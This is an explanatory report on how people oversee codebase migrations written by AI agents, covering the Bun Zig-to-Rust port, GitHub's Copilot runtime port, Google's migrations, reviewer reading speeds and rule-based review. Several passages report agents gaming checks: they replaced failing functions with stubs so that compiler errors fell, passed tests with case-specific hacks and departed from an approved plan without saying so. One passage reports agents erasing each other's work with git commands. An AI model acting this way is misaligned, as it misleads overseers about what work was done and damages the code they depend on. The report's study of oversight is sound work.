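# Human oversight of large codebase migrations written by AI agents

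## What a wholesale migration is and what approving one involves

A wholesale migration replaces the programming language, framework, platform or build system of an entire codebase (all of a program's source code) without changing what the program does. Companies consider one when the old technology keeps causing bugs, delays or expense. In the past, they rarely went through with it because the work took a team of engineers months or years. In 2026, AI agents (language models that edit files, run commands and act on the results for hours at a time) began to finish migrations of several hundred thousand lines in weeks or even days. They produce more code than anyone will read before deciding whether to accept it. Human oversight of such a migration consists of the ways people can still judge, deploy, maintain and take responsibility for the new code.

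### How a change reaches users

Programmers keep a codebase in a repository, a store that holds every past version of each file. The team builds what it ships from one line of versions, called the main branch. To change the code, a programmer works on a separate branch and then opens a pull request, a proposal to bring the changes into the main branch. The pull request displays a diff, a list of the lines the change adds and removes.

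Continuous integration (CI) servers then automatically build the changed program and run its tests. A colleague also reviews the change, which traditionally means reading the diff, asking questions and requesting corrections. Once the tests pass and the reviewer approves, someone merges the change into the main branch. Users of downloadable software get the new code only when the team publishes a numbered release, perhaps weeks later, but some teams that run web services release every merge within minutes.

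A person can therefore refuse a change before the merge and again before the release. Refusing it before the merge has always depended on somebody being able to read the diff, and agents were making that harder in everyday work too. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Brekelmans, 2026) reports that nine engineers at Microsoft merged 1,211 pull requests in one day in October. That is about 135 each, or one every four and a half minutes over a ten-hour day. Automated checks and agent reviewers examined all of them, while the engineers focused on the riskier changes and on cases where the checks or reviewers disagreed.

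### What counts as a wholesale migration

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a set of migrations for testing coding agents, divides migrations into four kinds by what the team replaces.

A language migration, or port, moves the code from one programming language to another, such as from C to Rust. The new language behaves differently by default, so whoever does the port has to reproduce the old behaviour deliberately. A framework migration keeps the language but replaces the ready-made structure that the application is built around, such as replacing Vue with React in a web interface. Much of the difficulty is that the old framework handled errors and converted inputs automatically, so the application's programmers never wrote code for those tasks. A platform migration moves the program to a different host environment. A program that moves from a Unix-like operating system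 to WebAssembly, a restricted environment for portable code, can no longer freely access files and processes. A build-system migration replaces the tools that turn source code into a finished package, such as replacing Maven with Gradle, and the contents of the package matter as much as how the program runs.

Hong and colleagues also define success exactly. Let O(R) be everything an outsider can observe of the program that repository R builds: its output, its exit status, the functions it offers to other programs, and the files it installs. A migration is complete when (1) the new technology builds the program and the old technology is gone from both the repository and everything the build draws in, and (2) O(new) = O(old).

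Programmers have long made bulk edits, in which one fixed script applies the same rule everywhere. These edits can produce a large diff, but they aren't wholesale migrations. The programmer Joel Spolsky gives a small example in *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000). Half the functions in a project had names starting with an underscore and the other half with "m_", and Spolsky's remedy was a text editor macro and five minutes' work. An InfoQ piece on refactoring with AI agents treats push-button conversions of this sort as a solved problem, unlike moving hundreds of thousands of lines of legacy code to a new platform. The two also call for different supervision. A reviewer who has understood the script and looked at a few of its results has in effect reviewed every edit, since the same rule made them all. Agents interpret each file afresh, so ten good translations are some evidence that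 the eleventh is good, but far from a guarantee.

### Why engineers advised against rewrites

Spolsky wrote the essay about Netscape, which went almost three years without a major release of its browser while it rewrote the code from scratch. Netscape's market share collapsed in the meantime. Spolsky called the rewrite the worst strategic mistake a software company can make, and for two decades programmers cited the essay when a colleague proposed a rewrite.

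Spolsky argues that the odd special cases filling two pages of an old function are bug fixes, which programmers mistake for a mess because code is harder to read than to write. One fix handles a computer that lacks a certain browser, and another handles a user who pulls out the floppy disk while it is in use. Each bug took weeks of real use to discover, even if the fix changed only a couple of characters, and a team that starts again throws all of these fixes away. The team also spends years with nothing new to ship, pays for code it already owns, and has no particular reason to expect a better result, since the people who learned from the first version have often left.

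Rewrites also tended to run late. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, from the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, describes the usual course. A team estimates nine months, but colleagues keep adding features to the old program, and the team must rebuild those too. At fifteen months the work is still unfinished for the same reason, and only a ban on new features lets the team finish after eighteen months, with luck. A team that gives up halfway is worse off than one that never started, because it has two systems to maintain.

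### The Bun port

Bun is a JavaScript runtime, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, typically on a server or a developer's machine. It also installs packages, runs tests and bundles code for the web. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in about a year in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer. In July 2026 Bun had more than 22 million downloads a month.

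In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) attributes the port to a long run of crashes and memory leaks. Many came from code that used memory after freeing it, freed it twice or never freed it. The Rust compiler rejects or prevents a large share of such mistakes. Sumner agreed that rewrites had historically been "a terrible idea" and at first expected this one to fail.

The old program had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Agents wrote the Rust version in 11 days, with Sumner directing them through written rules and repeated rounds of automated review. The diff added 1,009,272 lines. Sumner merged it on 14 May 2026, once Bun's tests had passed on every platform. Release was a separate decision, which he did not yet feel confident enough to make. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable version in Rust on 20 August, fourteen weeks after the merge.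 By then, Bun's developers had found and fixed a number of regressions, things that worked in the Zig version but failed in the Rust one.

Sumner puts the cost of the port up to the merge at around $165,000, which is what an outside customer would have paid Anthropic, the AI company, for the same model use. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did most of the work. The main accounts of the port therefore come from people with an interest in its success. Bun's source code is public, so outsiders can check some of what they report.

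### What agents changed in time and cost

Anthropic (2026), in *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code*, says that a million-line migration used to take four years and $3–4 million of engineering, and now costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Other companies report similar reductions. GitHub ported the runtime behind its Copilot assistant from TypeScript to Rust. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) gives the time and price, and notes that headlines crediting "one engineer" left out teammates who reviewed the work and built parts of it. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Stephen Toub, who led the port, on how long it would have taken before agents. Gergely's *We need to talk about migrations with AI* describes two smaller migrations, limited to test code, in which Airbnb and Asana each removed an outdated testing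 library called Enzyme.

| Migration | Estimate without AI | With AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, Zig to Rust, 535,496 lines of Zig | 3 engineers, about a year | 11 days, about $165,000 | Sumner |
| Copilot runtime, TypeScript to Rust, over 800,000 lines of Rust | a whole team, a year or two | about 14.5 weeks, roughly $120,000 | Downie, Jovanović |
| Airbnb, 3,500 test files | 1.5 engineer-years | 6 weeks | Gergely |
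| Asana, over 3,000 test files | about $6 million | 2 weeks, about $12,000 | Gergely |

The right-hand figures are much more reliable than the estimates beside them, since nobody did the same job by hand. Asana's $6 million came from multiplying a generous time per file by the number of files, and Gergely thinks it is probably too high. Sumner's estimate may be too low. In 2021, the software company Sentry finished converting 95,000 lines of JavaScript to TypeScript without AI. About ten engineers worked on it over a year and a half. Gergely puts the cost at $2–4 million, assuming $300,000 per engineer per year, which implies roughly 7,000 to 14,000 lines per engineer per year. Sumner's three engineers would have had to manage nearly 180,000 each. The jobs differ too much for the comparison to be conclusive, but it shows how uncertain such estimates are.

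The AI costs are also incomplete. The $165,000 for Bun excludes Sumner's time, the machines that ran the tests, and the security reviews and repairs that came after the merge. Even if the full cost were several times higher, the port would still be cheap compared with a year of a team's work.

Teams treat migrations differently when they are cheap. Mike Krieger, who co-leads a product group at Anthropic, had agents port a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript, threw away the complete result, revised the instructions and ran the port again, keeping only the third version. Nobody would have thrown away a year of human work like that. Anthropic also suggests that a year of memory-bug patches or one chronic bottleneck is now enough to justify a migration, which used to require a crisis. If so, people will have to approve far more migrations than they used to.

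Spolsky's objection about years without a shippable product mostly no longer applies. The risk of losing old bug fixes remains, though a port that copies the old code almost line for line also keeps its strange-looking special cases, provided that the agents translate them correctly. His remark about reading and writing code matters more now, because agents have made writing much faster but have done far less to speed up human reading.

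Some in the industry were aiming for this pace before the Bun port. On 20 December 2025 Galen Hunt, a senior engineer at Microsoft, advertised a job with the goal of eliminating all of the company's C and C++ code by 2030. Hunt described the team's guiding aim as "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". The post drew wide attention, and four days later Hunt added that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not using AI to rewrite Windows in Rust.

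The software engineering researcher Arie van Deursen objected in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*. Van Deursen admired the ambition but called it "dangerously naive" to suggest that AI would let a few engineers modernise a multi-million-line system in months. The worry was about board members in government and finance, who might put off work on their old systems while they wait for such an engineer to turn up. Van Deursen would have them start at once on five jobs:

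- untangle the system so that a team can replace it piece by piece;
- build up knowledge of what it is supposed to do;
- make the code more uniform;
- derive thorough tests from its present behaviour;
- arrange for old and new components to run in parallel, so that engineers can compare their results.

None of this translates a line of code, and all of it costs money.

Five months later the Bun port beat Hunt's number, with one engineer and a million lines added in under two weeks. This doesn't much weaken van Deursen's argument, because Bun already had much of what those five jobs are meant to produce. Its creator was still in charge and knew the code thoroughly, and its tests were in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against both the Zig and the Rust program. A tax authority with a forty-year-old payment system and few tests has neither advantage. Sumner did go against van Deursen's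 advice by replacing everything at once, because he thought a gradual port would fill the code with temporary connections between old and new. GitHub instead merged its port gradually, through 128 pull requests, and kept shipping releases throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

### What an approver has to find out

Whoever approves a wholesale migration, in one merge or in a hundred, has four questions to answer.

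Passing tests does not show that a migration happened. Hong and colleagues point out that if the expected results come from the old program, the old program passes every test by construction, so an agent that returns the repository untouched gets a perfect score. So does an agent that hides the old code behind a thin layer of the new language. Adding more tests doesn't help, so somebody has to look at what the repository contains and what the build compiles.

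Approving a migration involves judging whether the new program behaves the same as the old one. Tests and direct comparison of the two programs help, but only for the inputs that someone thought to try. Users may depend on behaviour that no one wrote down, including some that the original programmers would have called a bug.

A migration is harder to undo after it is merged. Before the merge, the worst outcome is the one Anthropic describes for modern migrations, having to delete the branch and try again. After the merge, colleagues write fixes and features in the new language, and once these are released, users come to rely on them. Going back then means giving up that work or redoing it in the old language.

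Approving a migration also involves judging whether someone can maintain the result, because the team takes on years of repairs to a million lines of code that none of its members wrote. Sumner raised this problem before starting, and chose a port that follows the Zig code closely so that engineers who knew the old code could find their way around the new code.

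## How much of a change people can read, and what dividing it achieves

Reviewers read code slowly. Researchers have measured their speed, which gives a rough idea of how much of a million-line diff a careful person could read before approving it. Teams usually split an overlong diff into pieces for several colleagues to read. Google has done this with its own code for more than a decade, and GitHub did it with its port to Rust in 2026.

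### Reading speed in studies of human-written code

Much of the common advice on review speed goes back to a study at Cisco, which Jason Cohen published in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006). Cohen had founded SmartBear, which sold review software. For ten months, 50 programmers working on Cisco's MeetingPlace conferencing product used that software to review each other's changes. It recorded the size of each change, the time the reviewer spent and the defects the reviewer logged, across 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code.

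Reviewers logged fewer defects per thousand lines as the changes got larger. Large changes are unlikely to be cleaner than small ones, so Cohen concluded that reviewers were missing more of the defects. He advised keeping a change under 200 lines if possible and never above 400. Reviewers did best below 300 lines an hour and still reasonably well up to 500, but beyond that they missed a large share of the defects. He also advised reviewers to stop after an hour, or 90 minutes at most.

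These are rules of thumb, and SmartBear had a product to sell. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, and the programmers chose their own speed, so some of the fast reviews that found few defects may have covered easy code.

Reviewers who read carefully also find fewer bugs than programmers expect. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, interviewed 17 developers at Microsoft, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Most said the main reason for review was to find defects, but only about one comment in seven concerned a defect, usually a small one. Twice as many were suggestions for improving code that already worked. The reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change.

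Reviewers at Google mostly review very small changes. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, analysed nine million of them. The median change touched 24 lines, which takes under four minutes to read at 400 lines an hour, and about 90% of changes touched fewer than ten files. Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing. The Bun port's diff was about 42,000 times the size of Google's median change, so none of these studies observed a review of comparable size.

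### A million lines at 400 an hour

At 400 lines an hour, halfway between Cohen's 300 and 500, one person would need about 2,520 hours to read the 1,009,272 lines that the Bun port added. That is 63 weeks at 40 hours a week, but hardly anyone can read code attentively for that many hours a week. With two 90-minute sittings a day, the job would take more than three years.

The reviewer of a port should also read the old code, because a wrong translation can look sensible on its own. Reading Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig at the same speed brings the total to about 3,860 hours, or 97 working weeks.

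At their peak, Bun's agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, or 78,000 an hour, which is 195 times as fast as this reader. Averaged over the 11 days, nights included, the port grew by about 3,800 lines an hour, still nearly ten times the reader's speed.

Human programmers write code much more slowly than their colleagues can read it, which is why review before merging was practical. The Stack's *Rewriting Windows in Rust* quotes Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, on a port of Windows code for handling TrueType fonts. Two developers produced 154,000 lines of Rust in six months, or roughly 3,000 lines each per week. A colleague could read one developer's weekly output in seven and a half hours, about a fifth of the time it took to write.

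Some ports by agents are still small enough to read. Andreas Kling, the founder of the Ladybird browser, used hundreds of small prompts to steer agents in porting part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust (quoted in Willison, 2026). The port took two weeks and came to about 25,000 lines, which one person could have read carefully in that time.

| Port | New lines | Reading time at 400 lines an hour | Time to write | Source |
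|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of Ladybird's JavaScript engine | about 25,000 | 63 hours (1.6 weeks) | about 2 weeks | Willison |
| Windows TrueType code, by two developers | 154,000 | 385 hours (9.6 weeks) | 6 months | The Stack |
| Copilot runtime | over 800,000 | 2,000 hours (50 weeks) | 14.5 weeks | Jovanović |
| Bun | 1,009,272 | 2,520 hours (63 weeks) | 11 days | Sumner |

Jarred Sumner says he went through "a lot of the code" in Bun's migration with the Zig and Rust versions side by side, and checked the work of the agent reviewers. Even if he had read for twelve hours on each of the 11 days, he would have covered only about 53,000 lines, or 5% of the diff. An approver in that position has to choose which files to read and rely on other evidence for the rest.

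Until recently, diffs of this size were hard even to display. *Rendering huge pull requests in the GitHub Copilot app* (Gimeno, 2026) describes how GitHub rebuilt its diff view to open a million-line pull request with hundreds of review comments. Reviewers can now scroll to any line, which is useful for spot checks but doesn't help them read faster.

*Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes Anthropic's migration of the service through which customers reach its models from Python to Rust. An agent wrote a first version of the core code in about a week. Establishing that it behaved like the old version was harder, whereas in many tasks, such as sudoku, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A reviewer who doesn't know about a quirk that users depend on won't notice that the new code lacks it.

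### People reviewing agents' pull requests

Most recent research on how people review agents' code concerns ordinary pull requests, which are much smaller than migrations. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) covers more than 456,000 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub. One developer used agents to submit as many pull requests in three days as they had submitted in the previous three years. Project maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's, even though the agents' changes were structurally simpler.

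In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with the coding agent Claude Code across 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of those merged went in without further modification. These rates could mean that the code was good or that nobody reviewed it carefully, and we can't tell which from merge records alone.

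*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) covers 33,707 agent pull requests from the collection that Li and colleagues assembled. Developers merged 28.3% of them less than a minute after the agent opened them. A careful reader gets through about seven lines in a minute, so a merge is weak evidence that someone read the pull request after it was opened. The figure doesn't measure carelessness, because some of these developers had probably watched the agent work first, and some changes were trivial.

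*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) cites a systematic review that drew on activity data from thousands of developers. Developers using AI opened more pull requests, but review times rose by up to 91%, and teams delivered no more overall. The data cover AI assistance in general, not only agents working alone.

In May 2025 Microsoft's .NET team began letting GitHub's coding agent propose changes to dotnet/runtime, the repository for the core of the .NET platform. Microsoft's engineers guard this code closely. It runs to millions of lines and includes a compiler and a garbage collector, the component that frees unused memory. According to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev, the agent opened 878 pull requests in ten months, and the team merged 535. The agent succeeded most often at cleaning up and removing code (84.7%) and least often at improving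 performance (54.5%).

The reviewers were evidently making distinctions among the agent's pull requests, of which the whole team reviewed about four per working day. Even at that pace, the team found that review had replaced writing as the bottleneck. Nearly two-thirds of the lines the agent added were tests, which also need careful reading because an agent can write a test that treats wrong behaviour as correct.

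### How Google divides a large change

Google keeps most of its code in one repository, where an engineer sometimes needs to make the same edit in thousands of places. Hyrum Wright, who worked on such changes there, explains how Google makes them in a chapter of *Software Engineering at Google* (2020).

1. The engineer writes a short proposal with the reason for the change, its expected effects and the approximate number of pieces. A committee of about a dozen experienced engineers considers it. They rarely refuse, but they often improve the plan.
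2. A program makes the edits throughout the repository. Engineers make them by hand only when there are few or when the edits are too irregular to automate.
3. A tool called Rosie splits the result along the boundaries between projects, so that each piece can merge without waiting for the others.
4. CI tests every piece, including code elsewhere that depends on it. Every three hours a special test run combines many pieces to save computing time. If the combination fails, the system tests the pieces separately to find the culprit.
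5. Rosie looks up who owns the code in each piece and asks an owner to review it.
6. The pieces merge one at a time, over days or weeks. An automated check then warns engineers who try to use the old pattern in new code.

Engineers followed this process to replace an outdated C++ component that had more than 500,000 uses. On peak days, they merged over 700 changes, touching more than 15,000 files.

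The fifth step worked less well than Google intended. Wright reports that local owners gave these pieces only a cursory look because they trusted the engineers who sent them. Google now asks owners to review a piece only when their knowledge of the code matters. Other pieces go to a global approver, who can approve changes anywhere in the repository. The approver uses software that approves every piece that fits the expected pattern, and reads only the exceptions.

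This shortcut works only for scripted edits. A team porting code with agents could copy Google's splitting and testing, but would need another way to review the pieces.

### Google's migrations with language models

Two papers from 2025 describe how Google added language models to this process. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, by Ziftci, Nikolov and colleagues, covers the move from 32-bit to 64-bit identification numbers, which Google needed because it was running out of the shorter ones. Software started from a known identifier and followed references to it through the code to find places that might need changing. A language model then edited those places, and automatic checks rejected edits that failed to build or broke tests. An engineer inspected and corrected the results before sending them to the code's owners.

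Three developers carried out 39 of these migrations in a year. They submitted 595 changes containing 93,574 edits, about 157 per change, and the model produced 69% of the edits. The developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier migrations done by hand. They submitted between two and three changes per working day, so there was time for someone to read each one. At their peak, Bun's agents wrote as many lines in 72 minutes as these developers submitted edits in the whole year.

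Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues describe several other cases in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* In one, engineers moved 5,359 files from the testing library JUnit 3 to its successor, JUnit 4, changing more than 149,000 lines in three months. About 87% of the model's code was committed without human edits. Reading all the changed lines at 400 lines an hour would take about 370 hours, or 29 hours a week over the three months, which is manageable when many teams share the work.

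By 2026, Google was using agents for harder migrations. *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) describes how Google moves machine-learning models from TensorFlow to JAX, two frameworks that organise a model very differently. A planning agent uses conventional software analysis to map which parts depend on which. The agents migrate each part only after the parts it depends on. A second agent groups the steps into manageable chunks, and a third writes and tests the code.

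On large YouTube models, this was 6.4 to 8 times as fast as migrating by hand, compared with twice as fast for the identification numbers. Agents did in a few weeks what would have taken engineers several months, and human experts then reviewed the work. Rogers and Ranganathan don't say how long the review took. As agents get faster, review will account for more of the total time.

### Piece by piece or all at once

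GitHub's port of the Copilot runtime to Rust is the largest well-documented case of an agent-written port that a team divided for review. The runtime manages Copilot's sessions, calls the language models and runs their tools. Microsoft's code editors and the Copilot command-line program depend on it, so GitHub could hardly pause releases for months. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes the port as a rewrite that wasn't affordable before agents. In GitHub's benchmarks, the Rust version was 3 to 6 times faster as a separate program and 6 to 21 times faster inside the host application. Running it inside the host application was still optional in October 2026.

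The team split the port into 128 pull requests. InfoQ notes that the old and new parts communicated through N-API, an interface that lets JavaScript programs call compiled code. The team could therefore replace a TypeScript component with its finished Rust version without changing the rest of the runtime. Automated tests and human reviewers checked the work throughout the port.

Even so, Jovanović says that no human read all 800,000 lines. If the lines were spread evenly, each pull request added about 6,250, which is more than 15 times Cohen's upper limit of 400 and would have taken nearly 16 hours to read carefully. Keeping each pull request to 400 lines would have required about 2,000 of them, or 28 every working day.

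Sumner objected that a gradual port of Bun would need temporary code. He was drawing on his experience of first building Bun, when he ported another program's JavaScript translator from the language Go to Zig by hand and learned to do everything at once.

Wherever old and new parts meet, someone has to write temporary code that converts data from one form to the other, and that code can have bugs of its own. This would have been especially awkward for Bun, which had a history of memory bugs, because a half-finished port would have passed memory back and forth between two languages with different rules for freeing it.

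Dividing a program can also require reorganising it first. Bun's Zig code compiled as a single unit, and Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 packages so that it would compile faster. Rust doesn't allow circular dependencies between packages, and many parts of the old code depended on each other that way. A preparatory change failed to remove all the circular dependencies, so agents had to work out where the remaining code belonged and move it. That exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. A team that wants to port such a program gradually has to remove at least some of its circular dependencies before it can add the first ported piece.

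Some changes are hard to divide. Abenhaïm asked an agent to change a 717,725-line program so that an AI request would keep running after the user closed its window. The rest of the code assumed that the window stayed open. At first the agent applied nothing, saying that a partial change to 160 interdependent files would leave the program inconsistent. It proposed ten steps instead, and Abenhaïm had it do the work in three.

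Abenhaïm confirmed each step but read none of the code. The change and some preparatory work added 34,770 lines. Reading them would have taken 87 hours, and the whole project took three days. He noticed no bugs in roughly thirty later sessions, but he was the program's only developer, and so few sessions by one person are weak evidence about rare failures.

A port done all at once is easier to keep consistent because all the agents follow the same instructions within a few days, and colleagues have little time to change the old program. In a gradual port, the last components may follow different conventions from the first, partly because the team has learned from its mistakes. But a gradual port also lets a reviewer who finds a bad habit in the tenth pull request keep it out of the remaining 118.

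Smaller merges make failures easier to trace. If something breaks after a 6,000-line merge, the cause is probably in those lines, whereas a million-line merge barely narrows the search. A team that releases between merges also gets user reports while most of the old program is still in place.

Dividing a migration into pieces doesn't clearly make mistakes easier to undo. A team can easily reverse the latest piece of a gradual port, but later pieces build on earlier ones, so removing the twentieth after merging the sixtieth may break much of what followed. Reversing a single large merge restores the whole old program at once, at least until colleagues have built on the new code.

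### Whether smaller diffs get better reviews

In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), Di Biase, Bruntink, van Deursen and colleagues asked 28 developers, some professionals and some graduate students, to review code either as one large change or as several smaller ones that each made sense separately. Those who reviewed the smaller changes reported fewer problems that weren't real and looked up more of the surrounding code, but they found no more of the actual defects and understood the purpose of the change no better. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

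An experiment on the order of files gives some reason to expect that dividing a change helps reviewers find defects. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) planted two defects in different files of a change and had 106 people review it. For one defect, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. For the other, position made no difference. The researchers also examined 219,476 pull requests on GitHub and found that files near the top received more comments. A reviewer who gets the last file as a separate change may look at it with fresh attention.

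In both experiments, participants had time to read everything. When agents write the code, the total amount is often the problem, and dividing the code doesn't reduce it. The agents that ported Bun saved their work in 6,502 small steps, called commits. In the busiest hour they made 695 commits, which added 44,000 lines. Each commit added 63 lines on average and would have taken less than ten minutes to read, but reading all 695 would have taken 110 hours. Similarly, the Microsoft engineers who, Brekelmans reports, merged 1,211 pull requests in one day had time to read only about 30 lines of each.

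Dividing a change helps if it brings in more reviewers. Google's developers spend 3.2 hours a week on all their reviewing. If each reviewer spent that much time on one port, reading the whole Copilot port in 14.5 weeks would take 43 people, and reading the Bun port in 11 days would take about 500. Google can find that many engineers for a change that crosses its whole repository, and each of them already knows the code they review. Most teams would have to slow the agents down or approve code that nobody has read.

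## Reviewing the rules and the process instead of every line

When nobody has time to read all the code, people can still read the instructions the agents followed and watch for mistakes that many agents make in the same way. The main lesson Anthropic draws from its migrations is that when agents produce bad code, engineers should correct the process that produced it rather than the code itself. People also have to check some of the results, because agents, unlike a script, may apply the same rule differently in each file.

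### The Bun rulebook and the table of lifetimes

Sumner and Claude, Anthropic's model, spent about three hours discussing how to express the patterns of Bun's Zig code in Rust. Claude wrote up the conclusions as PORTING.md, a rulebook for the agents that would translate the code. It had 576 lines when Sumner first committed it, according to Doolpa's *Bun Begins AI-Assisted Port from Zig to Rust* (2026). At 400 lines an hour, a person could read it carefully in about an hour and a half.

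*Bun (the js runtime) is being vibe-ported from zig to rust* (2026) reproduces the initial rules. Agents had to put each Rust file beside the Zig original and keep the same function names, field order and control flow, so that reviewers could compare the two. The first draft didn't have to compile. Where the Zig code was already unsafe, agents could write unsafe blocks, in which the programmer rather than the compiler guarantees memory safety. Each block needed a comment explaining why it was safe.

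An agent that couldn't translate something confidently had to leave a comment beginning `TODO(port)` and give the reason. The rulebook's rationale was "Flagging is better than wrong code". Other markers showed where an agent had rearranged code to satisfy the Rust compiler, or had dropped a technique that made the Zig code fast. A reviewer can search for these markers to find where an agent knew it was unsure or had departed from the original, but the search won't find mistakes the agent didn't notice.

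The migration needed a separate document on memory. The Rust compiler requires information about which part of a program owns each piece of memory and how long that memory stays in use, known as its lifetime. Zig leaves the programmer to keep track of this, so much of the information wasn't written down anywhere. Sumner had agents examine every field of every data structure, trace how the program used it and propose a lifetime. Two other agents checked each proposal, and the results went into a table called LIFETIMES.tsv.

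michaellady (2026), in *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust*, analysed the port's branch with the help of AI agents and counted 2,253 rows in the table, each with evidence for its classification. The translating agents had to look up the rows for their file. Agents working on different files at the same time could therefore treat the same memory in the same way. A wrong row would mislead all of them too, but correcting it before the translation started meant changing one line.

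Sumner read the rulebook and the table himself after agents had checked them for contradictions. At 400 lines an hour, reading both takes about seven hours, while reading the code would take 2,520.

### A trial on three files

Sumner then tried the rules on 3 of Bun's 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two agents reviewed it and a fourth corrected it. Anthropic also describes a comparison at this stage in which one agent translated three files by the rulebook, another translated them "like a senior Rust engineer", and a third turned the differences into new rules. The trial exposed two critical problems that would otherwise have spread through the codebase. Anthropic advises throwing the trial translations away, because their only purpose is to improve the rules.

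Such a small trial mostly reveals common problems. If a troublesome pattern occurs in half of all files, three files chosen at random will include it 87.5% of the time. If it occurs in 5% of files, that falls to 14%. The trial is still worth a few hours, because a mistake in half the files would take the most work to repair later.

### Correcting the instructions during the run

About two minutes after Sumner started agents on all 1,448 files, they began to interfere with each other. They shared one copy of the repository, and some ran git (version control) commands that set aside or erased all unsaved work, including other agents' work. Giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid every git command except one that commits a specific file. The agents then worked correctly but too slowly, so he made four copies of the repository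 and put 16 agents on each.

The instructions also forbade running the Rust compiler, which takes minutes on a program of this size. Mistakes it would have caught therefore accumulated until the next stage.

According to Anthropic, when a mistake kept recurring during translation, someone added a sentence to the rulebook and agents translated the affected files again. Correcting the mistake by hand would have fixed one file, and the next agent would have repeated it. The person in charge could look for patterns in the failures and leave individual ones to the agents.

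Agents took Sumner's instruction "let's get all the crates to compile" (crates are Rust packages) as permission to replace functions that had errors with stubs. A stub has the right name and inputs but doesn't do the function's work. The compiler accepts stubs, so the error count fell even though parts of Bun were now missing from the new code. Agents also began writing suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds.

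Sumner had the reviewing agents reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify. He says both habits stopped within a few hours of that one edit. He found the problem by looking at the agents' output. The instruction had seemed reasonable and the error count was improving, so neither had revealed it. At least one placeholder still got through and caused one of the 19 known regressions. An agent had filled in a temporary number, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real one.

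Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* describes the same tendency in work on a program that monitors other software. A maintainer used agents to replace the program's scripting engine, changing about 77,000 lines in five weeks. Before the agents wrote any code, the maintainer reviewed their plan and decided which parts could change and which had to stay identical because users' dashboards and alerts depended on them. Claude would still improvise around obstacles without reporting that they conflicted with the approved plan. The maintainer regularly stopped the agent, corrected the plan and started again. Claude also sometimes passed tests with a hack for the particular case, which only a person or another agent reading the code would notice.

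### Rules that nobody enforces

A person who reviews the rules still has to check whether the agents followed them. One rule required every Rust file to end with a short status note, but michaellady found that only 1 of 1,448 files had the note two days after the merge. No automatic check rejected files without it. A later clean-up may have removed some notes, so the count doesn't prove that the agents ignored the rule at the start.

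The rulebook also required checks on the layout of data that passes between Rust and other languages. michaellady counted 148 compile-time assertions in the merged code. Each one stops the build if a condition, such as an expected size, is false, so nobody can break that condition without noticing. An agent can still forget to write an assertion.

Reviewing the process includes checking how it combines the agents' work. michaellady reports that the process used a git setting that resolves conflicts by keeping one side's edits, which can silently discard the other side's. michaellady didn't establish that the port lost anything this way. A reviewer could have questioned that setting in a minute, but would have found it very hard to spot a lost edit among a million lines.

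By the time of the merge, the rulebook no longer fully described the code. After the first translation, agents fixed compiler errors, crashes and failed tests by editing the files directly. Fixing about 16,000 compiler errors alone took 1,610 commits. Each fix was a separate decision that PORTING.md did not record.

The team deleted the rulebook and the lifetime table from the branch just before the merge, and michaellady had to recover them from its history. michaellady also found no approving human review on the pull request. The commit record gives little idea of how closely Sumner supervised the work. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* sorts 6,755 commits by the time zone of the machine that made them and attributes 88 to Sumner's own computer, but he did much of his supervising by reading outputs and changing instructions, which those 88 commits wouldn't show.

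### Running the whole port and throwing it away

Krieger's port from Python to TypeScript needed a different kind of trial because he redesigned the program, so a file in the new version might have no counterpart in the old one. Sumner had kept the old structure, which made two translations of a file easy to compare. Krieger's rulebook was a design document. Anthropic recommends having agents attack such a design to find weaknesses, then testing it with a complete run that the team expects to discard.

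A sample of three files can easily miss a rare pattern, but each of Krieger's two discarded runs covered every pattern in the program, including those that cause trouble only when the finished parts work together. Krieger also waited until after translating to list the places where the two languages differ, such as Python code that never states what kind of object it accepts. He could wait because he would use any gap he found to improve the instructions for the next attempt.

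Starting again also makes weak rules harder to hide. If an engineer patches a bad result by hand, nobody learns whether the revised instructions would have produced a good one. But agents can translate the same file differently each time, so a third run may introduce mistakes that the first two didn't. Reading the discarded code helps reviewers judge the instructions, but the code that users will run still needs its own checks. Krieger compared the final code's behaviour with that of the Python program.

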